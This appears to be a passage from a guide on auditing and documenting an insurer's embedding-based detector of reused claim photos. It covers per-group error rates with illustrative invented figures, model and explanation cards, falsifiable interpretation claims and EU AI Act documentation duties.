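### Testing the threshold on the insurer's own claims

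An overall success rate can hide a high error rate in one group. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP's vectors and reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6 per cent on X-rays from two collections. The classifier labelled every image from one collection correctly but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the negative cases from the other.

The insurer therefore has to test its threshold on its own claims, separately for each group. Suppose staff confirm that 2,350 randomly chosen photos were new. The invented results below show how many of them the system flagged anyway.

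| Group | New photos | Wrongly flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, silver cars | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 2.3–6.9% |
| Daylight, other colours | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% | 0.6–1.5% |
| Night, all colours | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0–7.1% |
| All | 2,350 | 32 | 1.4% | 1.0–1.9% |

The overall error rate is 1.4 per cent, but the rate for silver cars is about four times that for other colours, and the intervals of these two groups do not overlap. The night photos have no errors, but there are only 50 of them, so their true error rate could still be the highest of the three groups. The insurer should choose the groups before it sees the results, because among 20 groups one may look unusual by chance.

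It also needs the rate at which the system misses reused photos. Staff could resubmit 100 old photos after cropping and compressing them. If the system flags 88, the interval for its detection rate runs from 80 to 93 per cent. This estimate applies only to cropping and compression, and fraudsters may alter photos in other ways.

How much a flag means also depends on how common reuse is. If one in 200 claim photos is reused, 10,000 photos include 50 reused and 9,950 new ones. The system would flag about 44 of the reused photos and about 135 of the new ones, so about three out of four flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. An investigator couldn't tell this from the customer's score of 0.94 or the encoder's benchmark results.

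If the insurer adjusts the threshold after seeing these results, it has to measure the error rates again on other claims. One test set may not be enough. Frias tried to repair the text check with a rule that combined cosine similarity and word overlap, and tested it on two sets of texts not used to fit it. The rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.750 on the first set and 0.533 on the second, which came from a separate writing session.

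### Inputs outside the test

If the system flags none of 3,000 randomly chosen new photos, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the false-flag rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This bound applies only to the population from which the photos were drawn, so it does not cover photos from a new type of camera or photos that someone has altered to fool the system.

Deliberate alterations can be much more damaging than ordinary variation. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used CLIP's text encoder to sort news texts by topic while a program searched for the most harmful single-character change. Accuracy under this attack was 44.5 per cent for the standard ViT-L/14 model and 63.3 per cent after training against such changes. A test with a few random typos would probably have missed many of these failures.

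Even a search of this kind covers only the changes it is allowed to make. The encoders that *SCAM* tested identified objects almost perfectly until a word appeared next to an object, and a test set of ordinary photos would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, if the insurer's 2,350 photos include none taken in snow, the insurer won't know its false-flag rate in the first snowy week until staff check photos from that week.

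## How to report the limits in evaluation documentation

On its catalogue page for the AlphaEarth vectors, Google tells users to work with all 64 coordinates, which it calls bands, because they "are not independently interpretable".

This is useful as an instruction, since a user who follows it will not draw a rainfall map from A57 alone, but it is unclear as a finding. Google might mean that no band can have a meaning, that its staff looked for meanings and found none, or that nobody looked. The page cites no test, and Rahman's correlation of 0.78 between A57 and precipitation suggests that a single band can be at least a rough indicator.

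The page is more precise about versions. Each image has separate version numbers for the model, the processing software and the dataset. Google produced the published vectors with version 2.1 of the model, but the paper by Brown and colleagues evaluates version 2.0. For version 2.1, Google restored samples from Antarctica, which raised the number of training sequences from over 8.4 million to over 10.1 million. It also added a US crop map as a training target. Anyone testing how well the vectors predict US crops needs to know this, because the model may have trained on the test labels.

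Google says the changes did not notably affect the evaluation metrics, but the page gives no figures for version 2.1. It also gives no figures for the remaining artefacts from satellite swaths and missing data, which Google describes as typically minor shifts in the vectors. Someone comparing a field across two years would need the size of those shifts to tell an artefact from a small real change. They would also need to know the dataset version, because Google regenerated the 2017 vectors in November 2025.

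Documentation for other encoders is useful in different ways. OpenAI's guide to its text encoders lists suitable tasks but does not explain the numbers in the embeddings. OpenAI's 2021 model card for CLIP puts every deployed use out of scope. The EmbeddingGemma paper describes the training losses, so a reader can work out where the axes come from, but not what they represent. An insurer could use these documents to rule out a use or identify a version, but would still have to measure the error rates on its own claims.

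### Cards for models, explanations and scores

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. These are short documents that describe a model's intended uses, its performance for different groups and its limitations. Developers often write little about the limitations. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) cites a study of 32,111 cards in which limitations and evaluation were among the least-completed sections.

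An auditor who has read only the model card should write "not in the model card" rather than "not disclosed", because the developer may have disclosed the information elsewhere. Xu and colleagues scored how much the developers of 26 code-writing models disclose about matters such as data rights, labour and energy. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 from the model cards alone and 2.82 after following the cards' references to papers and other documents.

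References can also lead readers to evidence about the wrong model. Xu and colleagues found documents that described a different variant or release from the one under audit. The AlphaEarth page avoids this confusion by stating that the linked paper evaluates version 2.0, but a reader who goes straight to the paper could easily miss the difference.

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a card for the explanations that come with medical AI devices. All four work at the US Food and Drug Administration. The first part of the card describes the explanation method, its intended users and task, its known failures and the design of the validation study. The second part reports four properties:

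- Consistency: small changes to the input, such as noise or a slight rotation, leave the explanation nearly the same.
- Plausibility: the explanation matches what experts mark as relevant.
- Fidelity: it reflects what the model actually used.
- Usefulness: people do the task better or faster with it.

Lago and colleagues illustrate their framework with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed to an output, but they intend it for other kinds of explanation too. An analyst could adapt it to coordinates. Suppose the insurer's supplier claims that the 217th coordinate tracks rust. The coordinate would be consistent if its value barely changed when someone resaved the photo, and plausible if its value followed an expert's rust ratings. To test fidelity, an analyst could alter the value and see whether the similarity scores change as the claim predicts. The coordinate would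 be useful if seeing its value helped staff judge flags more accurately.

The card sets no pass thresholds because the right ones depend on the application, but it does set an order for the tests. Lago and colleagues test consistency, then plausibility, then fidelity, and show experts only the explanations that pass all three. Requiring all three would be a poor rule for an audit. The finding that PubMedCLIP matched X-rays partly by their printed text is faithful to the encoder, but it would fail a plausibility test because no radiologist would mark the text as a sign of disease. Lago and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation of a flawed classifier can be implausible. An auditor should report such an explanation prominently, since it may be the most important result.

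*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that gathers published benchmark results for 5,816 models. For each result, readers can see whether the report includes the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it is comparable with other scores. The software lists missing information but gives no grades.

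Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of about 50,000 evaluation results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Different organisations had reported the same measurement in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 52 per cent of them.

The basic settings on their list, the randomness and maximum length of generated text, don't apply to an encoder. An equivalent list for encoders would include the encoder version, the crop and resize settings, any added prefix, the pooling and normalisation steps, and the number format.

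Reuel and colleagues also trace each score to the exact part of the benchmark that produced it. For example, they trace a score of 0.994 "on MATH" to accuracy on the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500. Scores for text encoders need the same detail, because 84.9 "on MTEB" means little unless the report names the tasks, the benchmark version and the measure.

### Claims that can turn out wrong

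A complete card can still contain a claim that no result could contradict. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's internals should meet three standards. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, reproducible if it holds up when someone repeats the analysis or uses somewhat different data, and predictive if it states in advance how the model will behave on new inputs.

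Suppose a translation model is trained on data in which every male person is a doctor and every doctor is male. A unit that affects the choice of masculine words could be tracking either profession or gender, and we couldn't tell which from the training data.

The insurer could have the same problem if nearly all the rusty cars in its archive are old, because a coordinate that correlates with rust ratings might be responding to the car's age instead. The two explanations imply different values for a rusty new car and a rust-free old one, so the supplier should commit to a prediction before anyone encodes such photos.

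Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the three standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are coarse judgements. Sparse autoencoders get a "no" for reproducibility, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that about half of the features in GPT-2 returned in nearly every training run. An auditor can be more precise by reporting how often the particular feature returned. Whether a claim is falsifiable also depends on its wording, so a vague claim from a probe is no easier to refute than one from an attention map.

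Checks of this kind are not routine. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eight had either not tested whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed that they were, and 15 said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty. The survey is small, and people who like such methods may have been more willing to answer. The paper ends with a checklist for research papers, which includes a precise definition of the explanation's purpose, claims that an experiment could refute, and a test with real users in the intended setting.

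### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some documentation for systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. For stand-alone systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, they apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

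The insurer's system may not be high-risk under the Act. In the version adopted in 2024, the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, which does not obviously include a search for reused photos in car claims. The insurer would need legal advice on this, but the Act's requirements are a useful template either way.

The main duties fall on the provider, roughly the firm that develops the system or puts its name on it. If the insurer builds the system around a rented encoder, it is probably the provider. *Article 11*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to write the technical documentation before the system goes into service and keep it up to date. Smaller firms may use a simplified form.

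The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the contents of this documentation, and the Commission's *Article 13* covers the instructions for deployers, the organisations that use the system. The last column of the table applies the requirements to the insurer.

| Provision | What the provider must describe | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2(a) | Pre-trained systems from third parties, and how the provider used or modified them | The encoder, its supplier and version, and any later processing of the vectors |
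| Annex IV, point 2(g) | Test procedures, data and metrics, with dated and signed reports | Threshold tests and tests of claims about coordinates |
| Annex IV, point 3 | Capabilities and limitations in performance, including accuracy for specific groups | False-flag rates by type of photo |
| Annex IV, point 4 | Why the performance metrics are appropriate | Why error rates at 0.92 matter more than a benchmark average |
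| Article 13(3)(b) | Where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output | What a score of 0.94 does and does not indicate |
| Article 13(3)(f) | Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret logs | The photo's hash, the encoder version, the score and the action |

None of these provisions requires the documentation to explain what every coordinate means. Article 13 concerns the system's output, which for the insurer is the score and the flag. A failed search for readable coordinates is not obviously a "limitation in performance", so the insurer might comply with the Act without reporting the failure.

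The Act covers encoders supplied as components. The European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI model or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amended text names AI models, but CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) had already counted them among the components the rule covers. An insurer could use the agreement to demand notice of new versions, the right to run tests, and a frozen copy of any encoder the supplier retires.

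Components that anyone can obtain under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. An insurer that downloads an openly licensed encoder may therefore have no supplier to question, but it must still complete its own documentation. The definition of a general-purpose model in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. CLIP's vectors serve many tasks, but other software usually makes the decision, so one could argue either way about whether CLIP meets this definition.

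A separate rule in Article 25 applies when someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless the original provider has clearly specified that the system must not be changed in this way.

### A reporting table

The Act does not specify how to word a limitation, and none of the cards described above is specific to embedding vectors. A simple solution is a table with one row for each claim about an encoder, listing the access needed to test the claim, the test and its control, the result, and what the result does not show.

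| Claim | Access needed | Test and control | Result to report | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate tracks rust | Stored vectors and rust ratings | Correlation on held-out photos; the same search on randomly rotated vectors | Correlation, interval, and how often rotated axes do as well | That the flag depends on rust |
| The vectors distinguish day from night | Stored vectors and labels | Probe tested on new cars; a separate test for each type of camera | AUROC with its interval | That the system uses the difference |
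| This photo produced this vector | Logs and the right to submit photos | Second encoding; repeats of other photos, and near-copies | Similarity and tolerance | Why two photos have a high score |
| Neighbours show the same car | Stored vectors from one encoder version | Blind ratings; comparison photos matched for colour and lighting | Share showing the same car in each group | Which details the encoder uses |
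| Backgrounds contribute to flags | The right to submit photos | New backgrounds; an edit that leaves the picture's content alone | Share of flags that disappear after each edit | Which part of the background matters |
| Few new photos get flagged | Scores for photos that staff have checked | Random sample, divided into groups chosen in advance | Error rate and interval for each group | The rate for kinds of photo outside the sample |

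Readers can use the access column to see whether they can check a claim themselves. A customer with only one photo and a letter can't check any of the claims in these rows, so she depends on someone with access to check them.

The supplier's claim might read "Coordinate 17 detects damage". No result could contradict this sentence, because it names no photos, no measure of damage and no standard for detection. A better version, with invented figures, is longer:

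> On 800 claim photos from 2025, coordinate 17 had a Spearman correlation of 0.31 with adjusters' damage ratings (95% interval 0.25–0.37). The analyst had selected it from 512 coordinates using 800 other photos. The analyst then repeated the selection and the test on 1,000 random rotations of the vectors, and 710 of them gave a correlation at least as high. The vectors hold some information about damage, but this test gave no evidence that coordinate 17 has a special link to it.

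Other common claims can be rewritten in the same way. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|
| "The stored vectors are anonymous." | "An inverter trained on our own written claims recovered the customer's name from 14 of 1,000 vectors. We tried no other inverter." |
| "The encoder ignores number plates." | "Blurring the plate changed the score by less than 0.005 in 195 of 200 pairs. All the plates were domestic." |
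| "The system is 98.6% accurate." | "The system wrongly flagged 32 of 2,350 new photos, including 12 of 300 silver cars in daylight. This says nothing about how many reused photos it misses." |

### "Cannot", "did not" and "not tested"

The claim "Coordinate 17 cannot be interpreted" rules out every method, including untried ones. The rotation proof does not establish this, because it concerns the training loss, not any particular trained encoder. An auditor can use "cannot" when a test needs access the auditor doesn't have. For example, someone with only stored vectors cannot find out how the encoder responds to an edited photo.

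"The tests did not find a meaning" applies only to the tests that were run, so the report has to name them and indicate how weak a link they could have detected. To measure this, the analyst can replace one of the 512 coordinates with an artificial one, made by mixing the damage ratings with random noise until the result has a correlation of, say, 0.5 with the ratings. If the search misses this planted coordinate, its failure to find a real one is little evidence that none exists. If it finds planted coordinates with correlations as low as 0.4, the report can give that figure as the weakest link the search was shown to detect.

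"Not tested" supports no conclusion in either direction. After the supplier changes the encoder, "not tested" is the correct status for every entry until the insurer has repeated the test on the new version.

Google's phrase "not independently interpretable" could mean any of the three. If Google never looked for meanings, it could accurately write "we have not tested whether single bands have a meaning", and users would know that the question is open. If it did look, naming the test would save others from repeating it. The advice to use all 64 bands would be sound in both cases.

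### The insurer's entry

This invented entry shows how the insurer might document one claim about its system.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and purpose | Flags a claim photo for staff review if its similarity to any earlier photo is above 0.92 |
| Encoder | Version 4.1, rented; 512 unlabelled coordinates; the supplier withholds the weights |
| Claim | Backgrounds contribute to false flags |
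| Access needed | The right to submit edited photos; the two photos in each flagged pair |
| Test | Staff drew 200 pairs at random from the false flags of 2025. They gave the newer photo the background of a random other claim and recomputed its similarity to the earlier photo. |
| Control | They cut out the car and pasted it back onto its own background, to measure the effect of editing alone. |
| Result | The score fell to 0.92 or below in 124 of 200 pairs (62%, 95% interval 55–68%), against 6 of 200 in the control (3%, interval 1–6%). |
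| What it does not show | Which part of the background matters; whether backgrounds also affect the detection of reused photos; how night photos behave, since the sample had only four |
| Coordinates | One search, for damage, found no coordinate that did better than rotated axes. Nobody has tested for other properties. |
| Remaining evidence | Both photos, the score, the logged hashes and encoder version, and false-flag rates by group |
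| Uses ruled out | Refusing a claim because of a flag alone; telling a customer that the system recognised the same damage |
| Valid for | Version 4.1 with the current crop settings |

In the control, editing alone rarely removes a flag, so most of the effect comes from the new background. Without the control, a reader could object that any clumsy edit might lower the score.

The customer needs a shorter text. Reuel and colleagues offer two views of the same record, one with the technical settings and one in plain language, and the insurer can do the same. Its letter might tell her that software rated her photo as very similar to one from an earlier claim, that similar backgrounds often cause such ratings even when the cars are different, and that the software cannot show which details it relied on. The letter should include the earlier photo, with any private details covered, and the name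 of the employee who compared the two. It must agree with the full entry, so if the entry rules out refusing claims because of a flag alone, the letter can't give the flag as the reason for a refusal.

### Whether a stated limit excuses opacity

Critics can object that such entries make opacity seem acceptable. A supplier could write "the coordinates have no known meaning" in every document, meet the form's requirements and carry on as before. The software by Reuel and colleagues is open to a similar objection, because readers can use it to see what is missing, but there is no consequence for leaving it out.

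The objection applies to a bare disclaimer. "The coordinates are not interpretable" gives a customer nothing to check and leaves the insurer free to use the score however it likes. The insurer's entry makes the insurer easier to hold to account. It names the tests, so a critic can point out that a single search for damage is inadequate. It lists the remaining evidence, which the customer can request. It also rules out certain uses, so anyone who finds a claim refused because of a flag alone can show that the insurer broke its own rule.

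The entry should also distinguish what the supplier withholds from what is unreadable. A supplier that attributes both its withheld weights and its unlabelled coordinates to "the nature of neural networks" is using the unlabelled coordinates as an excuse for withholding the weights.

A more fundamental objection is that the insurer should not use an opaque encoder if a readable method would work. Rudin makes this argument for high-stakes decisions, and Moshkovitz and colleagues also prefer interpretable models where they are feasible. Documentation cannot answer this objection unless it compares the encoder with an alternative. Point 2(b) of Annex IV supports including such a comparison, because it requires the rationale for key design choices and any trade-offs.

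One alternative for the insurer is software that finds matching points in two photos and draws lines between them, so that staff can see what matched. Suppose the encoder finds 88 of 100 reused photos after cropping and compression, and the point matcher finds 85 with fewer false flags. The insurer would then have little reason to keep the encoder, even if it documented the encoder's limits carefully. If the point matcher found only 40, the case for the encoder would be much stronger.

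The insurer also needs to check that the ruled-out uses don't occur in practice. Staff who see hundreds of flags may start to confirm them without looking closely, and the flags would then determine the outcome of claims after all. The insurer can test for this by mixing known false matches into the normal queue and counting how many staff reject.
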